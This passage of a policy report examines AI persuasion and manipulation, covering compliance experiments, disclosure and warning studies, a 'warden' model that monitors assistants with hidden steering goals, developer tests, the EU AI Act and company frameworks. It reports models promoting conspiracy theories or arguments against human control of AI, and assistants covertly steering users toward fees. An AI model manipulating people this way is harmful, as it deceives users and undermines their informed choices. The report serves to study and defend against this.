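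FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the test, reported the results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Later versions of their models made far fewer attempts, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion on the extreme topics, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its attempt rate was about 90% on a low reasoning setting and 25% on a high one. Because results vary this much between releases and settings, a good result for one model is weak evidence that the next will do well.

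Models that refuse extreme requests may still promote false claims. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15–20% of requests to promote conspiracy theories or to undermine human control of AI, and Claude Opus 4.6 promoted its assigned theory in 97% of conversations with Costello and colleagues' participants. Refusal also can't easily cover ordinary advocacy, because a model that declined all persuasion couldn't help people quit smoking. Safeguards can also be removed, and a version of GPT-4o without them attempted persuasion in at least 93% of cases in every extreme category.

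### Disclosing the source and disclosing the aim

A notice can tell people that they are talking to an AI or what the AI is trying to achieve. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared these two kinds of notice in a study of 1,500 British adults, each of whom chatted with a model that argued for a policy.

| What people saw | Average shift towards the policy (points out of 100) |
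|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 |
| A prominent "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label probably failed because at least 98% of participants in every group already knew they had talked to an AI. Labels can matter more when the source is unclear. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people were more willing to act on AI legal advice than on a lawyer's, but only when they didn't know which was which. Other studies have found that labels had no effect, as with the messages about student-athletes, or that people were more open to sources labelled as AI. A source label is therefore an unreliable defence against persuasion, though people may still have a right to know what they are talking to.

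Disclosing the aim and instructions halved the effect. People who received the disclosure argued back more and judged the conversation more manipulative. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties against it.

This may overstate what a plain statement of aim would achieve. Everyone in the experiment knew the chat came from a campaign promoting the policy, so even people without a notice had some idea of its aim. The fullest notice also quoted an instruction to hide the persuasive goal, which would make any campaign look dishonest, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that line from the effect of the rest of the notice. The effect might also weaken once people had seen many such notices, and an operator could lie about its aim.

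In the book-shopping experiment, by contrast, a warning and "Sponsored" labels had no clear effect on choices. When Salvi and colleagues later revealed which books were sponsored, people who had seen the labels were as likely as others to give up their book. Many may never have connected the labels with the chatbot's advice, and shoppers also had no prior opinion to defend.

### Warning people in advance

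A school or a browser could provide a general warning about chatbots, so the warning doesn't depend on the chatbot's operator being honest. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested such a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before a political conversation, some participants read that chatbots "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate" and may present information selectively.

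The researchers' main estimate is that warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by 48%, with an interval from 37% to 60%. Trust in AI generally didn't fall noticeably. In the second experiment, also telling some people which side the chatbot would take added no clear benefit.

That interval understates the uncertainty about the size of the effect. When the researchers combined the results in points instead of percentages, the warnings reduced the change by about 2 points out of 100. The average change without a warning was about 8.4 points, so the reduction would be closer to a quarter. This is only a rough check because the two averages weight the experiments differently, but "about half" may be too high.

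The experiments also did not test whether the warning made people better at telling good arguments from bad ones. If it weakens both equally, it would also make chatbots worse at correcting misconceptions. Warnings did not reduce the influence of the slanted writing assistants described earlier at all. This may be because someone chatting can argue with the AI, while someone using a writing assistant is busy composing their own argument from its suggestions.

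### Alerts during the conversation

An alert during a conversation can reach users when they need it, unlike a warning given beforehand. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) built a browser tool that reads a conversation and warns the user about tricks such as flattery or favouring a brand. They tested it with 150 people who used a chatbot that employed these tricks to plan a trip and research a presentation.

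People followed 71.7% of the slanted recommendations without the tool and 53.7% with alerts that asked them to reflect. With a version that made them write a response before continuing, they followed 63.0%, which was not clearly different from either figure. Briefing people about the tricks beforehand had no clear effect, whether or not they had to respond. However, each group had only about 30 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

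The alerts seem to have worked without making people better at spotting manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious replies, but 80% never flagged a reply that contained a trick, and those who received alerts did not flag replies more often than those who didn't.

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a second model, or "warden", that privately advises the user. In the study, 120 participants made decisions with an AI assistant, such as choosing an investment fund or a job candidate. Half of the assistants had a hidden goal, such as selling the fund with the highest broker fee. These assistants achieved it 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% with it. The warden was weaker than the model it monitored, which is encouraging if future persuaders are more capable than the systems available to check them.

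But it also gave false alarms. With honest assistants, the share of people who made the right decision fell by 8.6 percentage points. Whether the warden does more good than harm therefore depends on how common hidden goals are. If *h* is the share of conversations that have one, and every bad decision costs the same, the benefits and costs balance when:

35.0 × h = 8.6 × (1 − h)

This gives h ≈ 0.20, so if fewer than about one conversation in five had a hidden goal, the warden would cause more bad decisions than it prevented. That threshold is approximate, and some false alarms did little damage because people discouraged from giving an honest assistant access to a folder usually offered it specific files instead. But an always-on warden would need far fewer false alarms to be worth having in everyday use.

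The warden did worst in the hiring task, where it often wrongly flagged a fair discussion of two candidates' strengths as steering. Its 19-point benefit there could be due to chance. Selective advocacy is likely to be hard for any such system to catch, because a conversation doesn't show what the assistant left out.

### How developers test for manipulation

Before releasing a model, a developer can give it a covert goal and measure how it behaves and whether it succeeds. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The model tried to influence their views on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. A comparison group read cards slanted the same way. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for example by giving up part of a bonus.

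In many comparisons, the model was no more successful when instructed to use manipulative cues. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change in people's beliefs, while disparaging other groups was associated with more. These are only correlations, as with guilt in the donation conversations, but they are another sign that counting cues doesn't measure influence.

Test results for one topic or country can't be assumed to hold for others. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on supplements, and results in India usually differed from those in the UK and US.

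A test can also be too small to be reassuring. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro behaved more manipulatively than earlier models but found no evidence that it was more successful at manipulation. Kowal and colleagues point out that the odds of one kind of opinion change had more than doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that Google had too few participants to tell whether the increase was due to chance.

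### Auditing for a hidden slant

These tests measure what a model can do when researchers give it a goal, not whether a finished product has one. Outsiders who want to check a product usually have only its answers, while the company can also read the system prompt, the training data and the logs, or ask the same questions with and without a suspicious instruction.

Outsiders can still learn a good deal by checking a chatbot's claims, running the refusal test with the public version in Inspect Evals' *APE*, and asking thousands of questions to look for patterns. However, a rare slant is easy to miss. If a secret instruction affects one conversation in 100, an auditor who runs 100 conversations has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of never encountering it. Running 300 reduces that chance to 5%.

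An outsider may also notice a pattern in a chatbot's answers without recognising it as a slant. In the book experiment, the researchers could measure the slant because they knew which titles were sponsored. Without that list, an outsider would see only that the chatbot recommended some books more than others, perhaps because they were better. Velez and colleagues offer some reassurance about political opinion, concluding that a company would have to persuade openly to have much effect.

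The table compares what each safeguard can do about the three things a persuader may hide, and about false content.

| Safeguard | Hidden source | Hidden aim | Hidden method | False content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rule or training | No | No | No, selective facts can still mislead | Yes, mostly |
| Later correction | No | Only if it reveals the aim | Only if it explains the method | Yes, if it reaches the people misled |
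| Refusal | No | No | No | Depends on the model |
| AI label | Shows that it is an AI, not who controls it | No | No | No |
| Disclosure of aim and instructions | Only if it names the operator | Yes, if honest | Partly | No |
| General warning | No | Makes people suspect one | Partly | Not tested separately |
| Alerts or a second model | No | Partly, with false alarms | Partly, but omissions are hard to spot | Not tested separately |
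| Developer's manipulation tests | No | No, the testers supply the aim | Yes, for the cues they look for | Only with separate fact-checking |
| Outside audit | Rarely | Only if the auditor tests the right subject | Partly | Yes, for claims the auditor can check |

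## Laws and company rules against manipulation

A company that wants to mislead its users won't give them a second model that warns them. The law can bind such a company if a regulator can prove a breach. The most relevant law is the European Union's AI Act, which bans some manipulative AI and requires companies to make clear that their chatbots are machines.

### The EU ban on manipulative techniques

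The ban, in Article 5(1)(a), has applied since 2 February 2025, as Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory notes. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus compliance alert*. The ban has several elements, and Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* stresses that a case must meet all of them:

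1. **Technique:** The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. **Distorted behaviour:** Their objective or effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group.
3. **Impaired decision:** They do so by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, which leads to a decision people would not otherwise have made.
4. **Significant harm:** That decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

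The original proposal covered only subliminal techniques. The European Parliament pushed to add manipulative and deceptive ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Without that change, the ban would hardly apply to chatbots, since users can read every word of a chatbot's argument.

The ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate, because the second element can be met by an effect instead of an objective. This is hard to square with the word "purposefully". Still, a company that trained a chatbot to pick the replies that change the most minds, as the reward model did in the levers study, couldn't avoid the ban just by saying it never asked for manipulation.

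*Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains how the European Commission interprets the ban, but it doesn't bind the courts. Under this interpretation, the ban doesn't cover lawful persuasion, one sign of which is openness about the system's objectives.

### Applying the ban to a secretly slanted assistant

A company could secretly instruct its general-purpose assistant to argue for universal basic income whenever a user mentions jobs or taxes, and every statement the assistant makes could be true. Velez and colleagues' chatbot did something close to this for eight weeks.

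The technique is the easiest element to prove if a regulator can obtain the system prompt. The instruction is written evidence of purpose, and hiding it fails the Commission's standard. The company could reply that a true argument, stated openly, deceives nobody.

Distorted behaviour is harder to prove, because an opinion isn't behaviour and a regulator would need to point to something like votes, signatures or donations. Even then, the regulator could rarely say whose act the chatbot caused. In the invented petition experiment from the start of this report, 20% of the control group signed and 32% of the treated group did. If the chat put nobody off signing, 12 of every 32 signers in the treated group signed because of it, but nobody could identify them. The Act's reference to groups helps, since a randomised comparison can show that a group's behaviour changed.

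The company would argue that it did not impair users' decisions, because they can read the case against basic income elsewhere. The regulator could answer that people who think an assistant is impartial have no reason to look. But hidden arguments barely moved opinion in the eight-week experiment, so it would be difficult to call the impairment appreciable.

Significant harm is the hardest element to prove. Someone who votes for a party that promises basic income hasn't obviously lost money or health. Whether the policy would leave them worse off is a political dispute, and a regulator who tried to prove harm would have to rule that one side is wrong. The regulator could instead claim harm to democracy, but the guidelines concentrate on physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and treat wider harm to society as something that may accompany these.

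The ban applies more easily to covert selling than to covert political persuasion. Suppose the bank's assistant described earlier steers a customer with €20,000 into a fund that charges 1% a year, when an almost identical one charges 0.5%. The customer loses about €100 a year, which may not count as significant. Across 50,000 customers, however, the loss is €5 million a year, and the Act's preamble includes harm that builds up over time.

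### The duty to disclose an AI

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that an amendment to the Act came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027. The amendment left most of Article 50 unchanged. Those duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026). Companies with generative systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to label AI-made content, according to EY.

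The slanted assistant could comply fully with Article 50 by opening every conversation with "I'm an AI". It wouldn't have to reveal who gave it instructions or what they were. The evidence on labels suggests that Article 50 requires the less effective disclosure, since a chatbot's influence fell when people were told its aim, not when they were told it was an AI.

The EU's separate regulation on political advertising comes closer. Since October 2025 it has required political adverts to carry a label naming the sponsor. Its definition covers messages designed to influence a vote or legislation, however they are delivered, so it could plausibly apply when a party pays a chatbot company to favour its policies, though this reading is untested. An owner who slants a chatbot out of personal conviction would be harder to catch than one who is paid to do it.

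### American state laws

California's bot law, passed in 2018, forbids using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message and so sell them something or influence their vote. Clearly disclosing that it is a bot is enough to avoid liability. The law would therefore apply to a bot that poses as a voter and argues for a candidate online, but not to an openly artificial assistant with a secret preference.

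A newer Californian law, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. Operators must tell users that the companion is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. They must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, at least every three hours, remind users they know are children to take a break. People injured by a breach can sue. The law addresses dependence and self-harm, so a companion could follow all of these rules and still slowly talk a lonely user into a political cause.

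American rules on political advertising rarely apply to conversations with AI. Over 20 states regulate deepfakes in election material, but those laws cover fabricated pictures, video or audio, not arguments in text. Phone calls are an exception. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the law on robocalls, so a campaign generally needs someone's consent before using an AI voice to call their mobile phone.

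### Google DeepMind's threshold

Companies have also set rules for themselves, mainly in safety frameworks that commit them to test new models for dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework in September. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), released in April, sets the threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", where this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm.

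Google DeepMind tests a model before its first release. If the results reach an alert level, meant to give warning before a model reaches the manipulation threshold, staff assess the risk and plan a response. If a model reaches the threshold, the company needs a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing it. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderate security against theft of a model that reaches it, because manipulation does its harm slowly and society has other defences.

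The threshold is in the framework's section on misuse, meaning harm by people who abuse the model, so it wouldn't cover a decision by Google's own management to slant Gemini. The framework also lets Google judge that releasing a model adds little risk if similarly capable models are already public with few safeguards. Several companies already sell highly persuasive models, so each could cite the others' products to justify releasing its own.

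### OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as a severe risk. Its highest risk level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the category that April, on the grounds that persuasion didn't fit its new criteria. To be tracked, a risk must now be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

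OpenAI argued that many problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions. It said it would rely on its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

It did not say which of the five criteria persuasion fails. Measurability can't be the main obstacle, because dozens of experiments have measured persuasion. Persuasion most likely fails the last criterion, which is a poor fit for this kind of risk. If a chatbot moved a country's opinions by one point a year, the harm would not be immediate, and people could in theory be persuaded back, so it would never qualify however large it became.

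The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a "research category", its label for risks it studies but doesn't yet track. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe was more neutral, telling Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

European rules have since brought the subject back. The EU's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models, set out in the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), lists harmful manipulation among the risks that companies should assess. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* says the company endorsed the code. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet European and Californian law, includes harmful manipulation as one of four risks. It sets three tiers of danger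 for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

A test before release measures what happens once a conversation has started, but in the eight-week experiment, a persuader's main difficulty was getting the chance to persuade. Only monitoring can show that one customer is running 500 fake accounts. But monitoring happens after the fact, and the company doing it is unlikely to report itself. Tests can show that a new model is much more persuasive than the last one while there is still time to act, so the two methods work best together.

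OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the Preparedness Framework again. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to a security incident and a model with dangerous hacking abilities. The announcement doesn't mention persuasion.

### Rules for how models behave

The two frameworks concern extreme harm, and other documents cover everyday conduct. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promises to be open about the important rules behind its models' behaviour, including significant changes it makes through system messages. That would rule out secretly instructing ChatGPT to promote basic income. But OpenAI only encourages the businesses that build on its models to follow the same principles, so a bank with an assistant running on an OpenAI model could keep the assistant's instructions secret,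 subject to OpenAI's usage policies.

Anthropic's main rules are in the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. Under these rules, Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reasoning, and should appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. The constitution also offers the test that if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. The slanted assistant fails that test. Operators can still ask Claude to argue one side of a political question, within limits, because some of them, such as debating clubs, have good reason to want that. Anthropic's usage policy also prohibits customers from using Claude to run influence operations or deceive voters.

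Written rules don't guarantee that a model will follow them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* acknowledges that the Model Spec partly describes behaviour OpenAI is still working towards. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 after publishing its constitution for Claude, yet the model almost always promoted its assigned conspiracy theory when Costello and colleagues instructed it to.

### Proposals for new duties

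One proposal is a duty of loyalty. The law professor Jack Balkin has argued that companies that hold people's data and trust should owe them duties like those of a doctor or lawyer. For a chatbot, this would mean not steering users against their own interests for the company's benefit. The duty would cover the bank's assistant, and regulators would not have to show significant harm. The strongest objection is that users' interests are often disputed. It is hard to determine, for example, whether basic income is good for the person asking about it, and a company that decided this on the user's behalf could use the duty as a legal justification for steering them.

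Independent audits for political slant face a similar difficulty, because somebody has to define neutrality. Economists, for instance, are far more likely than the public to support a legal market in kidneys. A neutral chatbot might reflect the economists' view, reflect the public's view, or give each side equal space. If a government chooses the definition, it gains influence over what chatbots tell its voters.

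In the United States, a law requiring neutral answers would also face a free-speech objection. In a 2024 case about social media, the Supreme Court held that the government may not override a private company's editorial choices just to achieve a better balance of views. Whether a chatbot's answers count as protected speech is less settled.

An auditor can avoid much of this by comparing a model's answers with and without its system prompt, because nobody then has to decide which answers are right. The comparison requires the company's cooperation and would miss a slant that came from training.

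A law could also require companies to publish their system prompts. Anthropic already does this for its own Claude apps, and xAI began publishing Grok's after the "white genocide" episode. Companies that build products on other firms' models object that the prompt may be the most valuable thing they own, and that publishing it would help rivals copy the product and users get around its safeguards.

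That objection is fair against publishing the whole prompt but much weaker against disclosing an aim. A law could require a bank to tell customers, in one sentence, that its assistant favours the bank's own funds, and let it keep the rest of the instructions secret. American courts have generally accepted requirements to state plain facts about a product more readily than requirements to change what a company says. The remaining weakness is enforcement, because a company willing to hide a slant may also lie about it, and a regulator would need access to the prompt and the training records to find out.
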